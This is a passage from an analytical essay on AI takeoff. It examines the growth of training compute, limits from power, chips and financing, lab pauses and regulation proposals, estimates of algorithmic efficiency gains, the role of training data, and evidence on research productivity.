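The three factors multiply to about 3.6, while training compute grew 4.17-fold a year over the same period. The numbers differ because some models lack a figure for one of the three factors. Among models for which Epoch AI has all three figures, the product grows 4.27-fold a year.

Extra chips and longer runs cost money. Faster chips are also partly a matter of spending, because chip prices have risen along with performance. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars, so a dollar buys about 37 times the performance. On a logarithmic scale, the higher price accounts for roughly a third of the gain in performance.

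If developers froze their training budgets and chips kept improving at the recent rate, training compute would double about every 1.7 years instead of every five months. Chip performance per dollar has not improved steadily, however. It rose only 6 per cent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Further improvement also depends on chipmakers' research, which has grown steadily more expensive.

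The leading companies can't multiply their hardware by thousands as cheaply as Bostrom's hypothetical project on a personal computer could. Anthropic now spends almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and a thousand times that amount would be about a third of the world's yearly economic output.

### What happened to the trend of 2018

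A well-known extrapolation in this field failed. *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth each year. Five more years at that pace would have multiplied compute by about 200,000. Epoch AI measured 4.17-fold yearly growth from 2018 onwards, which multiplied compute by about 1,260 in five years, so extending the earlier trend would have overestimated compute by a factor of about 160.

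Part of the apparent slowdown comes from the choice of systems. The trend line ended with AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that used most of its compute to generate training data by playing games. Epoch AI excludes it and a sister program because including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Epoch AI also suggests, without much confidence, a physical reason why growth may really have slowed. Developers could quickly enlarge the small clusters of chips they began with, but beyond about 10²² operations they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware.

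Amodei and Hernandez noted that the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computing hardware, so absolute limits were still far away, but they did not claim that their trend would last. Spending on AI chips and data centres alone is now approaching a trillion dollars a year. A forecaster in 2018 would have been wrong to extend the trend and also wrong to expect growth to stop, since a slower exponential followed and has lasted for years. Both mistakes came from fitting a curve without asking what produced it. The decomposition helps because each of its parts has its own limit.

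The length of training runs will probably reach its limit first. A long run commits the developer to the chips and methods that were available when it began. Suppose that chips and software together improve at a continuous yearly rate g, and that a run of T years must finish on a fixed date. The longer it is, the older its methods, so its effective compute is proportional to

T · e^(−gT)

This is largest when the run length T equals 1/g, where g is the combined growth rate of algorithms and hardware. Epoch AI uses rates of threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in the rates gives a range of 6 to 14 months. If the trend since 2020 continues, frontier runs will reach the best length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

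Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. If they stopped getting longer and nothing else compensated, a fivefold yearly increase in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but they would then reach the other limits sooner.

### Power, chips and building time

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI chips drew more than 10 gigawatts when their total passed 15 million H100-equivalents, not counting power for servers and buildings. One gigawatt would supply roughly a million American homes. OpenAI alone went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts.

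There is no sign yet that electricity itself has run out, but sites with a large grid connection, permits and a builder are scarce. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to complete, and for a takeoff that delay may matter more than the eventual limit on electricity. A system that began to improve itself within weeks would have to use chips already installed, since no amount of money could get a new data centre running in time.

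Chips have been scarce too. Factories could make enough of the processors themselves in 2025, but Epoch AI found that production was limited by advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. That memory now accounts for 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the cost of renting an AI chip used to fall by about 30 per cent a year, but rose by 30 per cent in four months in the spring of 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described an industry that could not meet demand even with record spending. In October, Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

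This kind of shortage slows growth, but it is weak evidence against a takeoff, because the start of a takeoff could also cause one. Todd points out that if AI systems could do the work of skilled staff, companies would bid up the price of the chips that run them. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour and can run about ten copies of a model at the level of GPT-5, so its price could rise a long way before human workers became cheaper. Higher prices would pay for more factories and data centres. A few months of rising rents aren't enough to tell whether this process has begun or the shortage is temporary.

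### Who pays

The large technology companies have so far paid for most of the construction from their own profits, and that source is close to its limit. From mid-2023 to early 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70 per cent a year, while their cash from operations grew 23 per cent a year. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending would overtake operating cash around the third quarter. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more on capital in that quarter than their operations brought in. Google and Meta reached that point earlier than their individual trends had implied, though Google also paid a European fine and a large inventory bill that quarter. The four companies Fitzgerald follows still had $62 billion left after capital spending over the past year, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

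Companies can keep spending after they cross that line. All five can borrow, and they remain profitable because their accounts spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life. Anthropic's expansion shows how willing lenders have been. When the company announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease, and another $15.2 billion for five data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from this that capital is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

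The terms of the loans support a more cautious reading. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, and Google backs the rent on the data centres. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and that Anthropic's equipment lessor repays last. So only a small part of the lending depends solely on confidence in Anthropic and its chips. Broadcom and Google also profit from the AI boom, so if demand for AI fell sharply, they would lose sales just as lenders called on their guarantees.

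Customers eventually have to pay. Anthropic is the stronger case. It lost more than $8 billion on its operations in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), who read the full prospectus for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for those six months, $131 billion in cash, and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of compute. Its compute spending has been quadrupling each year, and another quadrupling would bring it to about $160 billion a year, more than all the cash it holds.

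OpenAI's position is weaker. In 2025 it earned $13.1 billion, spent $34 billion and made an operating loss of $20.9 billion. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. It spent about $2.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025 and about $2.10 in that quarter, so its spending seems to have fallen relative to revenue while the loss grew. But companies leave some costs out of "adjusted" losses, which may explain part of the improvement.

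More recent reports are less encouraging. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). OpenAI says that it is "rapidly growing". Newspapers had reported $70 billion in September, but that figure included the full value of sales through partners, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026). Anthropic counts its own partner sales in full, so the two companies' revenues are not directly comparable.

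A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI's revenue would have to keep growing to cover the cost of its computing capacity. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over six years, the useful life that Google assumes for its servers, this comes to about $7.2 billion a year before interest. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, its capacity will cost about $87 billion a year. Its present revenue would not cover that, but if revenue triples, after nearly tripling in the past year, it would cover the cost and leave money for salaries. The buildings last longer than six years, which lowers the figure, while interest and suppliers' profits raise it.

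### When growth must slow

The leading AI companies have been able to grow faster than the industry that supplies them because they started with a small part of its output. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies begin with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share grows by a third every year, doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's stock.

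Keeping up fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8 per cent of the world's present output. Epoch AI concludes that the growth of compute at the frontier can't last beyond the next few years unless AI itself greatly speeds up the economy. Yet on its trends page, the institute expects current trends to continue through 2030. The two are compatible only if the companies' share of the world's compute lasts that long.

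Early signs for 2027 suggest a more modest slowdown. Amazon and Google have both told investors to expect considerably higher spending, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies in his analysis will probably spend a trillion dollars. That would be a 37 per cent increase from about $730 billion, roughly half the recent growth rate. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving at its recent pace, new capacity would about double over the year, compared with the 2.5-fold growth since 2024.

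If spending grew more slowly, developers would still have a great deal of compute, because even a constant budget adds new chips every year and each generation does more for the money. But they could no longer get several times as much compute each year chiefly by spending more. Believers in a fast takeoff can argue that rapid spending growth needs to last only until AI systems supply enough research effort themselves. Sceptics can argue that the inflow of money has driven so much of the progress to date that past growth is a poor guide to what AI could do without it. The date when the inflow slows matters to both sides, and present evidence suggests it will fall between 2027 and the early 2030s.

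### Deliberate restraint

OpenAI twice slowed its work in 2026, a small test of Bostrom's proviso about deliberate measures. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. After a research model later gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

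These pauses were too short to show up in the growth of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, delaying the whole trend by eleven days leaves it about 5 per cent lower at any given date. The rules that OpenAI introduced afterwards may have a larger effect. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a model must pass one review before staff may use it and another before release. Such reviews do not change the budget or the number of researchers, but they can delay the point at which one model helps to build the next.

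Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used to measure the growth of compute and is now trying to restrain its use. He called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause, and set out a legislative plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let governments block risky training. It also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build its successor.

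The waiting period would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. A 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four, however quickly the models work. As long as every developer obeyed, a takeoff lasting minutes or days could happen only through a single enormous step, not a rapid series of smaller ones.

It is doubtful that every developer would obey. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's prospectus commits the company to accepting embedded evaluators, but makes the rest of the plan conditional on the whole industry taking part. In the same document, Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement as the core of its business and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei's September call, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called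 the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Agreement between companies also carries a legal risk. Chatbot subscribers have already sued four of them, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal pact, the Associated Press reported in September.

So far, the record comes close to the conditions Bostrom assumed. Companies raised or held most of their spending forecasts after the pauses, and Microsoft's cut came from late deliveries. The next few years may be different. Compute use would slow whether laboratories held back training runs out of caution or couldn't get chips or loans, so a slowdown in 2027 would count against Bostrom's premise only once someone had established which of these caused it.

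## How much cheaper has a given level of AI ability become, and why?

AI companies have bought far more compute and learned to get more out of it. In 2012 a network called AlexNet transformed image recognition. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute, a reduction of about 1.7-fold a year. The speed of these gains and the resources needed to find them are the most direct evidence available about recalcitrance.

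The best-known figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues analysed the pre-training of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, as Tadepalli reports. That is a 2.7-fold gain each year, which most writers round to threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, which is roughly what the interval implies.

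Differences between these rates compound quickly. A threefold yearly gain multiplies efficiency by about 240 in five years, and a tenfold gain multiplies it by 100,000. Estimates published since 2024 include both rates and some higher ones.

### Lines on a graph and statistical models

The simplest method is to choose a benchmark score and note each time a model reaches it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line fitted to these records on a logarithmic scale gives the yearly gain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) applies this method to a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median gain was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the scores Scher trusted most was about 60-fold.

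Each line is based on very few models, in some cases only two, and the gains in Scher's lines range from 2.1-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives an example of how so few models can produce extreme estimates. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies a yearly gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold.

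A critic suggested that Scher's result depended heavily on two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher removed them, the weighted average fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The spread between lines remains very large.

The alternative is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho and colleagues, whose capability scale joins many benchmarks together, assume that

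C = k · ln F + b

where C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The slope k shows how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the software. A rise in b means that the same compute now produces a more capable model.

To find k, they needed models that differ in size but share the same algorithms and data. They had enough information on three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, and the average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

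e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

With constant training compute, capability would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the actual rate of 0.55.

This calculation uses far more data than any single line on a graph, but its result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. A lower k implies a larger gain because if compute contributed less to capability, software must have contributed more. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

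Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also fitted a statistical model and got an estimate of threefold a year. Anson Ho collects these results in an essay and adds a personal best guess.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95 per cent) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95 per cent) |
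| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 1 to 50, across the three Llama families |
| Scher (2025) | Mostly pre-training, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold (median) | 2 to 200 (80 per cent), around an overall guess of 20 |
| Anson Ho's best guess (2026) | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80 per cent) |

The top row's range is much wider than the original paper's because it comes from a later calculation with updated data. The table supports little more than "several times a year". Individual cases are consistent with this. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Anson Ho calculates a gain of two- to fivefold a year from that pair.

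### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measured "catch-up", or how quickly developers reproduce an existing ability with less compute. Later developers know that the ability is possible, and they can train on the outputs of the model that reached it first. Scher kept models trained this way, called distilled models, in the data, arguing that developers will in practice use old models to train new ones. Ho and colleagues tried to leave them out.

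A takeoff depends on progress at the frontier, meaning how much further a developer with the most compute could get through better software alone. Nobody can observe this directly without training a very large model with old methods, which companies have no reason to pay for. Catch-up is easier to measure and probably faster, so Scher's 16-fold and 60-fold figures are poor estimates of frontier progress.

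The statistical models have a different weakness. The 2024 study assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given date, which its lead author, Anson Ho, now calls clearly false. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Whitfill argues that ignoring such differences could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

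The largest omission is post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress. In the studies that Anson Ho lists, single post-training techniques have usually improved performance as much as a five- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and the early reasoning models gained about as much as a tenfold increase would give on tests of science and mathematics. Anthropic has put the trend at threefold a year, but gave no reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, there is little data on how reinforcement learning responds to more compute, but the efficiency of reinforcement learning has probably improved substantially since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

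These gaps can make an estimate too low or too high. A study of pre-training alone misses every improvement made after pre-training, while one that scores finished models but counts only their pre-training compute includes the benefits of post-training without the compute it used. Scher believes this omission hardly matters because most of the models in the data used less than a tenth as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. Grok 4 is a known exception, and there may be more as reinforcement learning grows.

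Reasoning models also move some of the cost from training to use. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks, but it costs more to run because it writes far more text before it answers. Measured by training compute alone, this is a tenfold improvement, but a company that wanted to run a million copies of the model would also have to pay the higher running costs.

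### The falling price of using AI

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of using AI to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell by 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fell fastest in mathematics, by 16- to 19-fold a year, and more slowly in games, by seven- to tenfold.

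Prices depend on the cost of chips and the seller's profit margin as well as on software, so the 13-fold figure is not necessarily the rate of software progress. When a level of ability is new, its price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Nils Lehr, a reader of their article, raised the opposite problem, that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, so subsidies may explain some of the fall.

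*The Price of Progress* (2025), also led by Gundlach, tries to separate these causes. In its data, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Gundlach's team then looked only at open-weight models, which any firm can host and sell, to limit the effect of profit margins. They also divided out the improvement in hardware, about 1.3-fold a year, which left a gain of about threefold a year. Tadepalli puts the gain on GPQA Diamond at 3.22-fold, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

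This is close to the threefold estimate for pre-training and to Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of "maybe ~4x/year", which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists alongside the other two. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because training and running a model are different costs, and both could fall threefold a year for largely separate reasons. For example, a small model trained on much more text than usual is cheap to run but no cheaper to train.

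### Ablations and the missing factor of 290

Anson Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, to see what made training so much cheaper. If software efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. But the two designs are not very different. DeepSeek-V3 activates only part of its network for each token (a "mixture of experts") and uses newer methods of relating words to each other and tracking their order. It is hard to see how such changes could add up to a factor of a million.

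Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to account for the gains piece by piece. They began with ablation experiments on a small language model, in which they replaced one modern component with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. They tested five kinds of component, including the optimiser, which adjusts the network's weights during training. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

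The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results gives 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold saving over the older type of network the researchers started from. They then included published estimates for improvements they had not tested: about twofold for mixtures of experts, threefold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76-fold. The 2024 study implies a gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

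### Gains that grow with scale

They attribute this to the ablations being too small to show the most important gains. To test this explanation, they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM, the standard design for language before 2017, processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of earlier tokens. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets each token draw directly on all the tokens before it. Almost all of today's leading language models are Transformers.

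A language model's loss, L, measures how badly it predicts the next token. No model can predict text perfectly, and the researchers put the lowest possible loss at 1.9. Above that floor, the loss of both networks fell as a power of training compute, F:

Transformer: L − 1.9 ∝ F^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 ∝ F^(−0.067)

The small difference between the exponents has large effects. Halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. Each halving therefore multiplies the Transformer's efficiency advantage by about 18, so any figure for that advantage holds only at a particular amount of compute.

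An earlier version of the paper, described in Anson Ho's essay, estimated the gain at 6.3-fold for 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold for 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gave more than 20,000-fold, about the gain that needed explaining. In the revised version, the two measured gains are 7.9-fold and 29-fold, and the extrapolated total is 3,360-fold. The total is lower partly because the extrapolation stops at a smaller training run, 1.3 × 10²² operations, which the researchers take as typical of 2023.

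Two innovations account for 88 per cent of this total on a logarithmic scale, and everything else contributes only 2.6-fold. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes 352-fold, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from contributes another 3.7-fold. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Following the older advice wastes more compute as training runs get larger.

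If this is right, part of the measured progress needed no new ideas. Suppose a company trains a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that are identical except that each uses more compute than the last. Their efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary Transformer, so by the second measure there is no progress. Nothing in the data makes one baseline more correct than the other.

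### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments were small. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters (adjustable weights), and the final runs took three days on eight chips. The LSTM runs ended below 10¹⁷ operations, so the result for 2023 compute budgets assumes that a straight-line trend continues for five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed at its measured value, and the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

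The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs can scale. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs since. Better settings for LSTMs might shrink the gap. Despite these doubts, the same two innovations supplied most of the gain in all the variations that Gundlach and colleagues tried. The size of the gain is much less certain.

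*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* supports a similar conclusion by comparing models that companies released instead of training small ones. Over the period it covers, compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold.

Scale can't be the whole explanation, though. Anson Ho points out that AI capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. Innovations that help only in larger training runs can't explain progress made without them. Something else must have improved, most likely the data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test.

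### The case for data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data accounts for most of the improvement in algorithms. Millidge observes that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs vastly better than Meta's Llama 2, which is two years older, even though the two have almost the same architecture and training set-up. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that other models had written for the purpose. Millidge compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, and suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008.

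Such data cost money. Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay people to write and label training examples, each had revenue of around a billion dollars a year. Doctors and scientists write questions with worked answers, and contractors build working copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon for AI agents to practise on. Millidge concedes that the essay offers no detailed evidence and rests largely on experience in the field.

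Training on synthetic data, which is generated by another AI model, can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Millidge cites Microsoft's small Phi models as an example of how much a model of a given size can improve with better data. As with distillation, though, the usual accounts leave out the compute used to train the model that generated the data.

Millidge suggested settling the question by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute and seeing where the gains came from. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han have since done this on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data over those six years cut the compute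 needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

Those factors multiply to about 44, but moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 gave only about a 15-fold saving, or 1.57-fold a year, so here too the gains overlap. The yearly rate is about half the familiar threefold rate. Patel and Han think their models may have been too small to show gains that grow with scale, and they didn't study text written by experts or by other models. Their result for recipes fits the ablations, in which changes to the Transformer since 2017 also gave only a small saving.

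Data quality may matter less in large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits when developers remove poor text, but a large one can absorb nearly everything, and strict filtering would leave it too little to learn from. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although a newer dataset's creators claimed a tenfold gain. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing work on model design, because much of it keeps very large training runs from failing. That work makes more compute usable but doesn't reduce the amount a small model needs.

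The estimates also depend on the test used. The 2024 study measured how well models predicted standard texts, so exam-like training data contributed little to its threefold gain. Estimates based on benchmarks include all the improvement from such data, even where the model has improved more at the test than at anything else. This may be one reason they are higher. Anson Ho thinks correcting for this should lower them only slightly, since models can apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

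### How much of the progress did compute buy?

If gains grow with scale, a falling compute requirement is weaker evidence of low recalcitrance than it first appears. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that software progress may have been only 20-fold at about 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets. Spread over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, these totals are about 1.3-fold and 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, developers would have missed more than 60 per cent of the frontier gain if they had kept to small training runs. Crediting researchers with all of that gain overstates their productivity, because part of it depended on the rapid growth of training compute.

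Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm raises capability only if the developer has enough training compute to exploit it. Automated researchers could then invent excellent algorithms but gain little from them until someone built more data centres. Real algorithms probably don't depend on compute this strictly. Some improvements, including most of those in the ablations, help about equally at every scale, but these have been the small ones.

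Believers in a fast takeoff can reasonably reply that today's training budgets are already enormous. If the world had reached the budgets of 2023 with nothing better than LSTMs, inventing the Transformer at that point would have made training about 350 times as efficient with no extra chips, by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. This resembles Bostrom's picture of a project that lacks one insight and leaps ahead when it comes. Past researchers also had good reason to favour methods that suited growing budgets, and with a fixed stock of chips they might have found more methods that don't depend on budget growth. Anson Ho allows for this but suspects that such innovations are hard to find, since otherwise people would already have found them.

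Gains from data don't obviously require larger training runs, so a shortage of chips might not stop them. But they do require effort that a count of AI researchers leaves out. Millidge thinks it plausible that laboratories' spending on data has grown three- or fourfold a year. If so, some of the rapid progress reflects rapidly rising effort, and recalcitrance is higher than the efficiency figures alone would suggest. The supply of text is also limited. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of the web, and filtering can improve a fixed archive only so far.

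People disagree about whether AI could take over this work. Millidge expects advanced AI to take longer, because a system that needs experts to demonstrate each skill seems unable to learn as people do, and covering every skill by hand would be slow and very expensive. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han quote, notes that many past improvements in data came from trying a filter, training a model and checking its score, which automated researchers could do well. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but would not keep it from accelerating.

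## Are improvements to AI software getting harder to find?

The efficiency of AI software has been rising several-fold a year, but the number of people and chips at work on it has been rising quickly too. If each further percentage gain takes more work than the last, recalcitrance is rising, and a takeoff depends on how steeply. The standard evidence that research gets harder in most fields comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

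They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing a field's research spending by the wage of university graduates. Spending on equipment therefore raises the count, and a less able researcher on a lower salary counts for less.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while the industry's research effort rose 18-fold. By the end, each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as at the start. The factor depends on whose research is counted. They got an 8-fold fall with their most conservative measure, 26-fold with a broad one, and 347-fold when they counted only Intel, which did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971 and then grew enormously.

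The table gives some of their results from a 2017 working-paper version. The higher β is, the more quickly ideas get harder to find. The last column is 1/β, which equals the returns to research effort, r, if researchers never duplicate each other's work. Where two figures appear, they come from two versions of the calculation.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
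| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 | 0.14 or 0.22 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 | 0.15 or 0.27 |
| Sales of listed US companies | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Ideas can get much harder to find in a field where r stays far above 1. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet r is about 17 times as high for chips, because β measures the fall in research productivity relative to the progress made over the same period. Chips improved by 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell by 7 per cent a year. The economy's efficiency improved by only about 1.5 per cent a year while research productivity fell by 5 per cent a year. Even the Intel figure implies an r of about 2.6.

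Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* commentary objected to the word "harder". It argued that chips had become 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling unsurprisingly took about 25 times as many researchers as the first. By those figures, the effort per added transistor fell more than a millionfold. Bostrom defined recalcitrance in absolute units like these, so in his sense the recalcitrance of chip design fell steeply.

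Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found a more serious weakness when they reanalysed the data on the US economy. Research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that their correlation was 0.974. The 66 years of data were equivalent to about three independent observations for separating the effect of duplicated work from that of ideas getting harder to find. Erdil and colleagues estimated r at about 0.25, close to the published figure, but they couldn't rule out that the measured research had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). It is reasonable to believe that research drives progress, but here that is an assumption, and the data add little support for it.

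### Thorstad's argument and the reply to it

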